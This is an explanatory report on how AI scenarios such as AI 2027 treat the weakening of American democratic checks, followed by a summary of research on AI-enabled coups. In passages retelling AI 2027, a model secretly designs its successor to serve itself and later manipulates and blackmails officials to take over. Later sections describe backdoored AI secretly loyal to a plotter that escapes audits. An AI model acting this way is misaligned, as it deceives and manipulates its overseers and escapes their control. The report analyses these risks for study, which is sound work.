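# How AI scenarios written since 2024 treat the erosion of American democracy

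## What is democratic backsliding, and where can it enter an AI scenario?

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening, by those in office, of the institutions that keep a government accountable (the legislature, the courts, the press and elections). Political scientists developed the idea largely by studying countries in Latin America, eastern Europe and Africa, and several of them now apply it to the United States. Since 2024, forecasters, research institutes and commentators have published detailed stories of how very capable AI might arrive, most of them set largely in America. The best known is *AI 2027*, which was published in April 2025 and gives dates for the events it describes. At some point in such a story, a president gets a briefing, signs an order or takes charge of a company, and how far that president can go depends on whether anyone has the power to refuse.

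Surveys of AI and democracy do not always treat control of the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, as a separate topic, though it is often the main plot of AI scenarios. In *AI and Democracy*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, George and Klaus (2026) sort AI's effects under elections, citizen deliberation, government services and social cohesion. They worry about power concentrating in a few Silicon Valley firms, but they do not give control of the labs its own heading.

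### Four terms for what can go wrong

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, defined the term as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of the institutions that sustain a democracy. This definition includes military coups as well as gradual erosion, and she warned that the term has little practical meaning until someone specifies the kind of backsliding. Later research has dealt mostly with gradual backsliding, and this report uses the term in that sense. Between 2006 and 2008, for example, President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal curtailed protest rights, tampered with the electoral calendar and created a new upper house dominated by his own appointees.

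Executive aggrandizement is backsliding in which an elected leader removes checks on the executive one at a time, often by legal means. According to Bermeo, its defining feature is that each change either goes to some sort of vote or comes as a legal decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can claim a mandate for it. In Turkey, for example, voters approved constitutional changes in 2010 that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law then gave the justice minister power over appointments to the council that governs judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

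*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) attributes opponents' failure to stop this earlier to polarization, rulers' control of the legislature, and the smallness of each step, which leaves the opposition divided and disoriented. These small steps also make aggrandizement hard to fit into a dated scenario. Nobody can name the day the Turkish courts stopped being a check, for example, and writers who look for turning points will tend to miss a process that has so few.

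A self-coup, in which a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful power, happens on an identifiable date. Bermeo counted five in the 1990s, including Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992, but found only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. More recently, on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on late-night television and sent soldiers to parliament by helicopter. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) describes citizens and staff barricading the entrances while lawmakers forced their way in and voted unanimously to block the decree. Yoon withdrew it within six hours. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and a ruling is due on January 26, 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol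 appeals life sentence*.

The soldiers broke the glass of the assembly building to get in that night, but then hesitated to use further force and did not stop some of the opposition lawmakers who climbed the walls, according to Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders*. About 190 lawmakers reached the chamber. The newspaper infers the soldiers' motives from video footage and an opposition aide's impression, but The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) also describes disobedience among the lower ranks as crucial to the outcome. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, classes the episode as a self-coup that came at the end of years of backsliding, and counts Yoon's politicization of the security sector as part of the groundwork.

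Competitive authoritarianism is a regime that holds real elections but tilts them by using the state against the opposition. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced the term in 2002. Their original test, reprinted in the Journal of Democracy's *What Is Competitive Authoritarianism?*, is that incumbents break the democratic rules so often that the regime "fails to meet conventional minimum standards for democracy". In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020), Levitsky and Way summarize it as competition "that is real but unfair".

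Hungary under Viktor Orbán is a standard case of democratic backsliding. *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt, 2026) recounts how his government used its control over licensing and government contracts to persuade the parent company of Origo, the country's most-read news site, to fire the editor and later put the site up for sale. A firm with ties to Orbán, funded by government-allied banks, bought it. The state did not nationalize anything. A frontier AI lab that depends on federal contracts, export permissions and merger approvals is open to similar pressure, and a scenario writer who watches only for a formal seizure could overlook it.

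Yet elections in such a regime are still worth winning. In April 2026 Orbán lost power after 16 years, and Than and Komuves reported in *Hungary's conservative icon Orban defeated by centre-right opposition* that the winning party was on course for 138 of 199 seats, enough to undo his constitutional changes. This fits Bermeo's hopeful claim that the current mix of backsliding is easier to reverse than the older one. In an AI scenario, however, the speed of recovery also matters, and it has ranged from six hours in South Korea to 16 years in Hungary. If the decisive events in AI take place within a year or two, a country could be capable of recovering and still have the wrong government when they happen. A government with very capable AI might also be able to stop oppositions from returning to power through elections, as they have until now.

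Whether the United States already belongs in this category is disputed. NPR (2026) reports that some experts now apply the label to the country, a use that the people who coined it never imagined.

### The American checks, and what they could do

Levitsky and colleagues are among those experts, and they hold that the country crossed the line in 2025. They also say it still has stronger defenses than other competitive authoritarian regimes, including an independent judiciary, professional armed forces, federalism, a livelier press and elections that the opposition can win. The Steady State's *Accelerating Authoritarian Dynamics*, a 2025 assessment by former US intelligence officers, draws attention to less visible parts of government, such as inspectors general and the civil service. Neither work discusses frontier labs in this context, so the right-hand column below applies ordinary American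 law and practice to them.

| Check | What it could do to a frontier lab, or to a president who controls one |
|---|---|
| Congress | Refuse money for a government AI project or attach conditions to it; subpoena executives and officials and question them in public |
| Courts | Block an order to seize or merge labs; protect a lab that the government punishes for refusing |
| Independent agencies | Investigate a lab's mergers, disclosures or treatment of customers without the White House's permission |
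| Inspectors general (watchdogs inside federal agencies) | Audit how an agency uses a lab's models and report abuses to Congress |
| Civil service | Decline to carry out an unlawful instruction; give candid warnings about a model; blow the whistle |
| States | Pass their own AI laws, sue the federal government or a lab, and run the elections |
| Press | Publish leaked evidence of a secret project or of AI surveillance of opponents |
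| Elections | Replace the president, or hand a chamber of Congress to the other party |
| Soldiers' duty to refuse unlawful orders | Deny a president the force to occupy a data center or a legislature |

Few of these checks do much alone. An inspector general's report achieves little if no committee in Congress takes it up, and a judge who rules against the White House needs officials who will obey the ruling. In Seoul the vote ended martial law, but the lawmakers could vote only because they got into the chamber. An author who writes "the courts strike down the order" therefore still has to say who complies.

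The checks also differ greatly in speed. A judge can block an order in a day, but a full case can take years, and federal elections come every two years. Events in many AI scenarios move faster than full cases or elections, so a constitutional system that is fairly healthy by the standards of political science can still respond too slowly.

Almost every row involves a person who can refuse to do something, such as a clerk, an auditor, a reporter or a sergeant. AI could change how backsliding works, as well as speed it up, by replacing these people. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by relying on advanced AI instead of many human supporters. The argument that such a coup is possible starts from the observation that leaders have always needed those supporters.

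The labs are hard to place in the table because their role depends on who controls them. An independent lab is a possible check on a president, since it is a rich private organization that can hire lawyers and refuse a contract. Levitsky and colleagues count private wealth and private institutions of this kind among the American opposition's advantages. A president who takes control of a lab removes that check and gains a tool against the others.

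### Stories and probabilities

A narrative scenario is a dated, causally connected story of one possible future, written to test or convey expectations. A probability forecast instead assigns a number to a defined event by a set date, such as "a 15 percent chance that the federal government owns a majority of a frontier lab by the end of 2029" (an invented figure). With many such forecasts, one can check whether events that a forecaster called 15 percent likely happened about 15 percent of the time.

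Nobody can score a scenario in this way, and nearly every detailed scenario, good or bad, is unlikely to happen exactly as written. If a scenario has twelve steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all twelve happen is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7 percent. A critic can more usefully check whether each step follows from the last, and what the author has assumed, without saying so, will stay the same while everything else changes.

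That second complaint has a simple arithmetical form. Let *T* be the event that a small group ends up in sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and let *C* be the condition that the constitutional checks still work when it arrives. Then

P(*T*) = P(*T* given *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*T* given not *C*) × P(not *C*).

A scenario set in a country with working checks covers only the first term. Suppose, for illustration, that *T* has a 5 percent chance of happening if the checks work and a 30 percent chance if they do not, and that there is an 80 percent chance that they work. The total chance of *T* is then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 10 percent. A reader who takes 5 percent as the total underestimates the risk by half. With other numbers the gap could disappear, but readers cannot debate the assumption that checks work unless they notice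 it.

### Four ways to treat the regime

A scenario can treat that condition in four ways. This classification is the report's own and is not an established one in political science. One invented sentence, "the President orders the labs to merge", is enough to illustrate it.

The regime may be an unstated default, which the scenario relies on but neither mentions nor defends, as in "In March the President orders the labs to merge, and by June their researchers share a building." The scenario doesn't explain what made this possible. Perhaps the order rests on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Perhaps a lab sued and lost, or nobody dared to sue. Most readers will assume a normal constitutional order out of habit, but the sentence would read the same if the checks on presidential power had already gone.

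A scenario may state its assumption about democratic backsliding and hold it fixed: "In this story Congress and the courts keep the powers they had in 2024. The President orders the labs to merge; one of them sues, and loses on appeal." Because the assumption is explicit, readers who doubt it can ask how the story would change without it.

An author who is unsure whether backsliding will occur, or who thinks the rest of the scenario depends on it, can make it a branch, where the scenario splits into different continuations: "The President orders the labs to merge, and a judge blocks the order. In one version the White House appeals and waits. In the other, federal agents enter the data centers that night."

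Or the regime can be the outcome that the story explains: "The President orders the labs to merge, puts loyalists in charge, and has the new company's models do the work of the officials who objected. By the next election nobody with any authority is left to dispute the count."

A long scenario can include a stated assumption about elections, a branch that depends on a court case and no mention of Congress, so it makes sense to classify the treatment of each institution separately. The unstated default is the hardest to identify, because silence can also mean that the regime makes no difference to the plot. One way to tell is to change the condition, for example by supposing that the President ignores the judge or that Congress does whatever the White House asks, and see whether the plot changes. If an AI system escapes human control in a week and the story ends there, the plot may be the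 same under any constitution, and the omission matters little. But if public anger and a congressional hearing force a lab to slow down, the plot depends on a press that can print the story and a Congress whose subpoenas people still obey.

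## What happens to Congress, the courts and the president in AI 2027?

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), Congress issues subpoenas and passes one relief bill, no court decides anything, and the president ends up sharing control of superintelligence with a group of technology executives. Most of the scenario's discussion of Congress and the courts is in footnotes and appendices.

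The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to superintelligence, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. He wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), an article on the team's later proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

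### How the authors built the story

The authors worked through one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and scrapped the result and started again many times. They also drew on tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the arrival of very capable AI. Players have included congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, more than a dozen exercises informed the scenario and hundreds of people reviewed the text. A later teaching guide to *AI 2027* attributes different figures to the authors, roughly 25 exercises and over 100 reviewers.

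Each game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just automated programming and China has stolen its model. The team chose that moment partly because it thinks major government intervention is unlikely before then. In some games the governments stay passive and the leading company ends up with the power. These games can help identify plausible moves, but they can't show how likely those moves are. A four-hour game with at most fourteen players probably also favors actors who can decide in a single turn, such as a president or a CEO, over a legislature that has to hold hearings and count votes.

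Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors write in the website's notes that the scenario's dates reflect something like their most likely outcome, and that their median date for human-level AI was somewhat later. They hope that none of the scenario happens.

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, which was written first, OpenBrain presses on and its AI systems eventually take over and kill humanity. The slowdown ending describes how humans would most likely stay in control from the same starting point.

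### Why OpenBrain courts the White House

In late 2026 the Department of Defense quietly starts to hire OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, using a flexible type of federal contract that avoids many of the usual procurement rules. AI 2027 says it specifies this type of contract to be concrete, not out of confidence that it is the right one. The government later extends its hold on the company mostly by changing this contract.

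By January 2027 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, and the company keeps it secret. AI 2027 lists who knows its full abilities: 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 government officials and several people who spy for China. Of the officials, 15 work at the White House, 10 each at the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and 5 at the US AI Safety Institute. All 50 belong to the executive branch. The list includes nobody from Congress, no judges and no inspectors general.

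In February the company presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute. It wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". AI 2027 explains in a footnote why Congress and the courts can't: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop."

That answer contains four claims, which would hold under different conditions. Congress and the courts would be slow in 2027 even if every legislator and judge were independent. They are out of the loop because of the secrecy just described, so briefing a few committee chairs would partly fix that. How divided they are depends on elections. Only deference to the president (POTUS) sounds like democratic backsliding, and the "and/or" means that readers can leave it out. AI 2027 doesn't specify how much weight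 each claim carries, so it is hard to tell whether its authors expected the checks on the president to be weaker in 2027 than in, say, 2015.

The same footnote lists favors a friendly White House could do for a lab, such as cutting red tape, preempting state legislation and perhaps slowing competitors. Preempting state law normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. AI 2027 must therefore assume that Congress goes along or that the president acts without it.

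The unnamed President also receives a memo with options up to full nationalization. His advisers from the technology industry advise against nationalization, and he settles for extra security terms in the contract. China steals the model anyway. He then adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team and authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent. Presidents normally notify at least the leaders of Congress and its intelligence committees of covert action abroad, but nobody in the story does.

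By this point AI ranks second on the administration's list of priorities. AI 2027 suggests a few crises that might rank first, including "some domestic political upheaval", but doesn't elaborate. This is the closest the scenario comes to considering what else might be happening to American government in 2027.

### Clearances, wiretaps and a plan to take data centers

In May, under the defense contract, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models has two months to obtain a security clearance. Most employees get one quickly. Some non-Americans, people with "suspect political views" and AI safety sympathizers are sidelined or fired, the last group because they might blow the whistle. AI 2027 doesn't say who decides which views are suspect or whether anyone can appeal.

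This amounts to a loyalty screen at a private company, and it removes the kind of people who might refuse an instruction or leak it. Losing good researchers would normally hurt a lab enough to make a government hesitate, but AI 2027 points out that OpenBrain loses little because AI already does so much of the work.

In July the trailing AI companies push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They fail because OpenBrain has enough support from the President. AI 2027 mentions no bill or vote, and the President's opinion seems to settle the matter.

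By August 2027 officials are wiretapping OpenBrain employees, which catches the last Chinese spy. AI 2027 doesn't mention warrants. The White House also draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if those companies' CEOs resisted, but that perhaps the government could buy them off. So the courts still have some force, because they make the White House prefer a deal to seizing the data centers.

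### A committee created by contract

In September OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against them. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo about it to the New York Times. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the company's alignment team, who try to give the models the intended goals. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority.

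All of this fits the standard account of how American government works, but AI 2027 never reports what becomes of the subpoenas. Nobody testifies, and no bill to restrain OpenBrain comes to a vote.

The White House amends its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management body of company leaders and government representatives. It also considers replacing the CEO with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense employee protests. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has established oversight.

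No legislature approved this arrangement, no statute defines the committee's powers, and the Senate does not confirm its members. Because the committee rests on a contract, the White House and the company could presumably change its rules again without asking anyone else. Bermeo's typical aggrandizer at least needs a public decree or a vote, which opponents can rally against much more easily than a contract amendment.

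The committee soon has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. If the same ten people sit on both versions of the committee, two of them changing sides decides whether humanity survives. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fear of the model. The leaked memo therefore helps bring about that ending, which it couldn't do if newspapers were afraid to print it.

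### Reasons to act first

OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent by slowing down, and the President looks for a way to protect the American position. He negotiates with the other leading companies, then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced projects at five of them and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

AI 2027 explains in a footnote that the companies' cooperation makes the merger legally possible. Their leaders accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and much of their staff join the merged project. This is a fairly realistic way around the courts, which can rule only when someone with standing brings a case, so a president who satisfies every likely plaintiff doesn't have to defy a judge. However, AI 2027 doesn't mention shareholders, who might object to token payments for enormously valuable assets.

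The people in charge of the merged project begin to notice how much power they hold, and a few fantasize about taking over the world. If superintelligent AIs follow human orders, whoever is at the top of their chain of command has a workforce that nobody can match. The AIs' goals and rules are in a document called the Spec, which is vague about who has final authority but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. A few executives and security staff could also tamper with the Spec unnoticed to create a secret loyalty, so that the AIs worked for them while appearing to obey everyone else.

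Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine how such people might justify themselves. A company insider thinks he has to move before the President does, because the longer he waits, the more likely the President is to make the AIs loyal to himself. The President thinks that nobody voted for the CEO who currently controls the AIs, and that no unaccountable company should have such power. He plans to "start with an executive order to reassert democratic authority" and find a longer-term solution later.

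Each side fears what the other might do, and each has a point. The President's reasoning is also a small example of executive aggrandizement, including the claim of a democratic mandate. Normally a court or legislature could calm both sides, because they could expect it to stop whichever of them acted first. In AI 2027, neither Congress nor the courts know enough to do that.

None of the people in a position to seize power try to. Some have scruples, and others worry that their allies or the AIs would betray them. They would also have to deceive the alignment team, whose work is keeping them alive, and OpenBrain's new models reason in readable English, which makes secret loyalties harder to hide. AI 2027 doesn't list prosecution or impeachment among the reasons, although the fear of betrayal by allies does suggest that somebody would still punish the plotters.

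AI 2027's appendix on power grabs describes in more detail what a president could do. He might argue that, as commander in chief, he should command the military AIs. If he succeeded, they would have a singular loyalty, meaning that they were openly designed to obey one leader or office. Someone with this formal authority could then order the AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal, which, according to the appendix, would "probably not even be illegal". AIs that had learned to obey the law might therefore comply.

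As a safeguard, AI 2027 suggests training AIs to follow the rule of law. In an ambiguous constitutional crisis, the AIs would obey their best interpretation of the law or stay out of the dispute. But if a deferential Congress or Supreme Court had already widened the president's powers, a law-abiding AI would respect those wider powers. Democratic backsliding before superintelligence arrives could therefore weaken the safeguard.

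### Rules for sharing the AIs

The committee's members settle on a truce. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and must approve any change to the Spec as a full body. Project leaders' orders override those of others in the project, and the committee's formal orders override any individual leader's. The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the top models, so nobody can secretly use the models to plot.

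These are real checks and balances, but they protect only the ten to twenty people on the committee from one another. Under the Constitution the president commands the armed forces, which in 2028 are filling up with robots and drones that these AIs design and help to run. Yet if the president and the committee gave conflicting orders, the AIs would apparently obey the committee, and half or more of its members could be executives whom nobody elected. This protects well against a president who wants the AIs for himself, but it also means that electing a president no longer settles who commands the strongest force in the country. AI 2027 states the rule in a footnote and doesn't discuss a conflict between the president and the committee.

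In practice the President still leads on foreign policy. In February 2028 he consults the committee and his advisers on how to deal with China, then chooses the most confrontational of three strategies himself. Congress has no part in that decision. The only law AI 2027 describes Congress passing in this period provides displaced workers with relief payments like those of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The 2028 election

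The Vice President runs to succeed the President in 2028. AI 2027 doesn't explain why the President isn't on the ballot. Presumably he is the man who began his second term in January 2025, and the Twenty-Second Amendment bars him from being elected a third time. The scenario assumes he respects this limit but never mentions it.

By March the committee's best model could be the world's best campaign adviser, and the members support different candidates. Some argue that a sitting government should be able to ask it which policies people want. Others reply that the government's opponents should then be able to ask it too. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might blow the whistle. They also expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if the committee picked the winner. As with the data centers, the courts'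 expected reaction restrains people even though no court hears a case.

In AI 2027, the President has several allies on the unelected committee that controls the AIs, and the opposition has few supporters there. Enough members still vote to keep the AIs' role in the campaign "mostly-symmetric", so whatever fairness the election has depends on a majority of a very small group. When voters at town halls ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to have control instead. He answers that Congress would be much too slow, which is also the first complaint in the scenario's February footnote, and most of the public accepts his answer.

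The election looks less fair than AI 2027 suggests. In May 2028 the public gets access to a superhuman model instructed to improve public sentiment about AI, and according to a footnote, nobody tells the public about those instructions. AI is the main issue in the campaign, and the Vice President belongs to the administration that promoted it. He trails badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins easily in November.

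AI 2027 attributes his recovery to a peace deal with China, a slower arms buildup and greater openness, and never connects it to the hidden instructions. But those instructions amount to a superhuman covert persuasion campaign, and the President sits on the committee that controls the AIs. On a strict reading, this election would fit Levitsky and Way's description of competitive authoritarianism.

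### Whether democracy survives the committee

After the election, the committee keeps control of the AIs, and the world gets much richer. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly targets real crime, and people's AI advisers try to answer honestly "except on certain topics".

In an appendix on who rules the future, AI 2027 argues that this arrangement can't last. Because intelligence is now cheap, people would eventually work out how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee would then have to give up its power or use the AIs to end democracy, possibly after purging some of its own members.

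In the hopeful path, the committee splits. Members who favor democracy warn Congress or the press about a plot, and Congress demands that a more democratic body, such as itself, control the AIs. Congress couldn't achieve much if all the AIs opposed it, but a divided committee can't use them for only one faction. More committee members might then give way, because few would want to defend the less democratic side in public. A larger group is also more likely to include people who care about outsiders, so power could spread from Congress to the voters. If some legislators wanted to keep power for themselves, others might be able to stall them until the next election.

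On the darker path, some committee members have no scruples, and others fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes if they lost their position. The AIs could offer them a takeover with very little risk of failure, perhaps one that kept the appearance of democracy by steering public opinion. AI 2027 calls both paths plausible and gives no probabilities, but it says the committee would most likely have fought over this and settled it by 2028, before outsiders noticed anything.

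This appendix is in some tension with the February footnote, because the Congress that might rescue democracy may also have been too deferential to the president to restrain a company. If a deferential Congress learned of a plot by executives, it could just as easily give the White House sole control.

### The race ending

In the race ending, Congress and the presidency survive in name only until everyone dies. After the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he sides with them.

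By the end of 2027, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and nearly everyone with access does so for hours a day. Agent-5 slants its advice, brokers favors between politicians and perhaps blackmails an especially stubborn official. According to AI 2027, it could plausibly attempt an open coup at this point, but humans could still shut it down, so it works through the existing political establishment. This ending never mentions the 2028 election. By 2029 the political institutions are "too thoroughly captured" for resistance, and in 2030 the AIs release biological weapons.

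The takeover in AI 2027 resembles democratic backsliding in its method, since it is gradual, mostly follows the rules and leaves every office in place. Once Agent-5 advises everyone in power, the strength of the checks between them hardly matters. It matters more in the weeks before, when Congress might have kept Agent-5 from spreading through the government by enforcing its October subpoenas or cutting off the money for the defense contract. AI 2027 explains Congress's failure only in the footnote from February.

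### Does the scenario assume a healthy constitution?

Sorted by the fourfold scheme, the scenario treats different institutions in different ways.

| Step in the story | What the authors do with the check | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain courts the White House, February 2027 | Set Congress and the courts aside in a footnote | Stated assumption |
| Clearances and wiretaps, May to August 2027 | Mention no warrant, appeal or watchdog | Unstated default |
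| Leak and subpoenas, October 2027 | Rely on a free press and an active opposition | Unstated default |
| Oversight Committee, October 2027 | Explain the contract and leave out Congress's consent | Unstated default |
| Merger of the labs, November 2027 | Explain that the companies choose not to sue | Stated assumption |
| President leaves office, 2028 | Give no reason | Unstated default |
| Fair access to AI in the 2028 campaign | Explain it by the committee's motives and votes | Outcome |
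| Control of the AIs after 2028 | Describe two possible paths in an appendix | Branch |
| AIs capture the government, race ending | Tell it step by step | Outcome |

The table omits the October 2027 fork, which concerns AI safety, because the constitution is the same in both branches.

*AI 2027* assumes that Congress and the courts are weak, at least compared with a president who has secret information and events on his side. It treats the press, the election calendar and the president's willingness to leave office as much more reliable.

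The slowdown ending, the happier of the two in AI 2027, depends more on American democracy than the other does. If Congress did whatever the White House wanted in October 2027, little would change, since its subpoenas lead nowhere in the story anyway. If a court blocked the merger of the labs, OpenBrain would lose the fivefold advantage in computing power that lets it regain its lead over China, and the slowdown ending would become much less safe. That ending would hardly work at all if newspapers couldn't print the memo or the President refused to leave in January 2029, yet AI 2027 gives the least support for assuming that the press could publish and the President would go.

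### Critics and replies

Prominent critics challenged the scenario's timing and method more than its politics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom the AI Futures Project thanks among its reviewers, called it "a work of fiction". When a co-creator later moved the timeline back, Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was also annoyed. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered doubts about their method on a Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), less than two weeks after the scenario was published. None of this addresses whether Congress would behave as the scenario describes.

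One political objection is that a future in which ten to twenty people control superintelligence shouldn't count as the good ending. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a later piece by the AI 2027 team, largely agrees, calling the extreme consolidation of power in the committee a "less-than-desirable component of that ending". The scenario's appendices describe the slowdown ending as a best guess at how people might muddle through with luck, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and say explicitly that it isn't recommended as a plan.

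That answers any charge that AI 2027 endorses rule by committee. It doesn't explain why the President leaves office on schedule, or why a committee stacked with his allies gives his opponents equal access to the best campaign adviser in the world. AI 2027 does invite alternative scenarios, and offers $2,500 for a high-quality one.

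## How could AI help a small group take over an established democracy?

AI could help a small group take over a democracy by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers whose refusal to cooperate would normally stop the group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this argument in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which they wrote for the research organization Forethought and published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They argue that the danger exists in any political system, with one leading lab or several, and whether or not developers learn to give AI the goals they intend.

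The paper makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. It argues that the most likely plotter at first seeks much less power, and may sincerely believe that holding back would lead to disaster. This makes the argument easier to apply to democratic backsliding, because the early steps of backsliding seldom look like part of a plot.

### Why takeovers have needed so many people

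Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse to help them. Davidson and colleagues mention the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when the two most senior officials at the Justice Department left their posts rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The third in line did fire him, but the refusals made the order notorious, and Nixon resigned the following August.

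Whether soldiers refuse to join a coup depends heavily on what they expect other soldiers to do. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers rarely want to fight their colleagues, so in a crisis most try to end up on the winning side. A coup succeeds once enough of them expect it to, even if most would have preferred the old government, which is why a small part of an army has sometimes been enough. American soldiers are mostly loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be, so a plotter would find it very hard to convince them that everyone else had already joined.

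Davidson thinks a plotter might need the loyalty of only about 10 percent of an automated force, provided the other 90 percent were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. AI 2027 suggests that AIs could stay out of such a dispute, but if Davidson is right, this would help whichever side has machines that will act. When soldiers hesitated in Seoul in 2024, it helped parliament because President Yoon had no other force to send.

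### What the AI would have to be able to do

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running a government, persuading people and breaking into computer systems. They also assume it can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that the AI of April 2025 was far less capable than this.

One calculation of the size of the AI workforce divides the computing power that the largest AI company might have in 2030, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates of what a human brain uses, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, that gives between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, against about 1,800 for an American employee, so even the lowest figure equals nearly five million full-time workers. The federal government employs roughly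 two million civilians. The range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but its low end would still be enough to do most of a government's desk work.

Some of these abilities may arrive well before others. Davidson told AXRP that he was surprised by recent studies that found AI about as persuasive as the best humans, though he was recalling them from memory. He expected strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, because developers can't easily give a model quick, clear feedback on whether a political plan worked.

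### Singular loyalty

Singular loyalty means openly designing AIs to obey one leader or office. It favors a head of state, who can demand such obedience in public. A president also heads the executive branch, so he can extend the commander-in-chief argument from AI 2027's appendix to AI that replaces civil servants. A senior general could benefit too, if the AIs obeyed him. Singular loyalty weakens the checks provided by soldiers' duty to refuse unlawful orders and civil servants' ability to object, stall or blow the whistle.

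This can happen without anyone planning a coup, for example if a president simply wants his program carried out. The people who write the AI's rules will also struggle to specify what it should do when laws, orders and ethics conflict, and a war or other emergency would leave them less time to argue about it.

American law may not forbid a robot army loyal to the president. Davidson told AXRP that such an army would go against the clear intention of the Constitution, but he couldn't be confident the text ruled it out. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that the Supreme Court tends to go by the text. A prominent legal theory also holds that the president personally controls the whole executive branch. According to Forethought's 2026 follow-up, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government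 could rescind it at any time. No rules deal specifically with general-purpose AI in the military.

### Secret loyalty

The head of an AI lab has no legal authority to command an army, so he would have to rely on AI that was loyal to him without the knowledge of the agency that bought it. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a lab that has already replaced its engineers with AI. Few humans, if any, would be able to notice the tampering there, and each generation of AI could build the same loyalty into the next, until AI with that loyalty reached the armed forces. Government officials, senior employees and foreign spies might also try this.

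Secret loyalty in AI systems weakens the checks that rely on inspection, because an inspector general, an independent agency or a congressional committee could examine a system and find nothing wrong. The president could also be the victim, if his own forces were secretly loyal to someone else.

In experiments reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who tested models only from the outside usually missed a secret loyalty planted in the model, while checks on the training data worked much better. But a lab's leaders control the training data and can withhold it from auditors.

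### Exclusive access

A few people have exclusive access if only they can use the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as development gets more expensive. Once AI can do AI research, the leading lab could also pull far ahead of its rivals.

A lab's leaders have this advantage by default. A president would have to intervene to get it, for instance by merging the labs under government control or by restricting the best models on national security grounds. A few officers could get it if they alone had clearance for the strongest cyber tools.

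Exclusive access to the best AI weakens checks that depend on the two sides being fairly evenly matched. An opposition party has to compete with the president's campaign, a congressional committee has to ask questions his staff can't easily deflect, and anyone who sues the government needs lawyers who can keep up with its own. The two parties now recruit strategists and lawyers from much the same pool. If the White House alone could use an AI that was better than any of them, Congress and the courts could keep all their formal powers and still fail to check the president most of the time.

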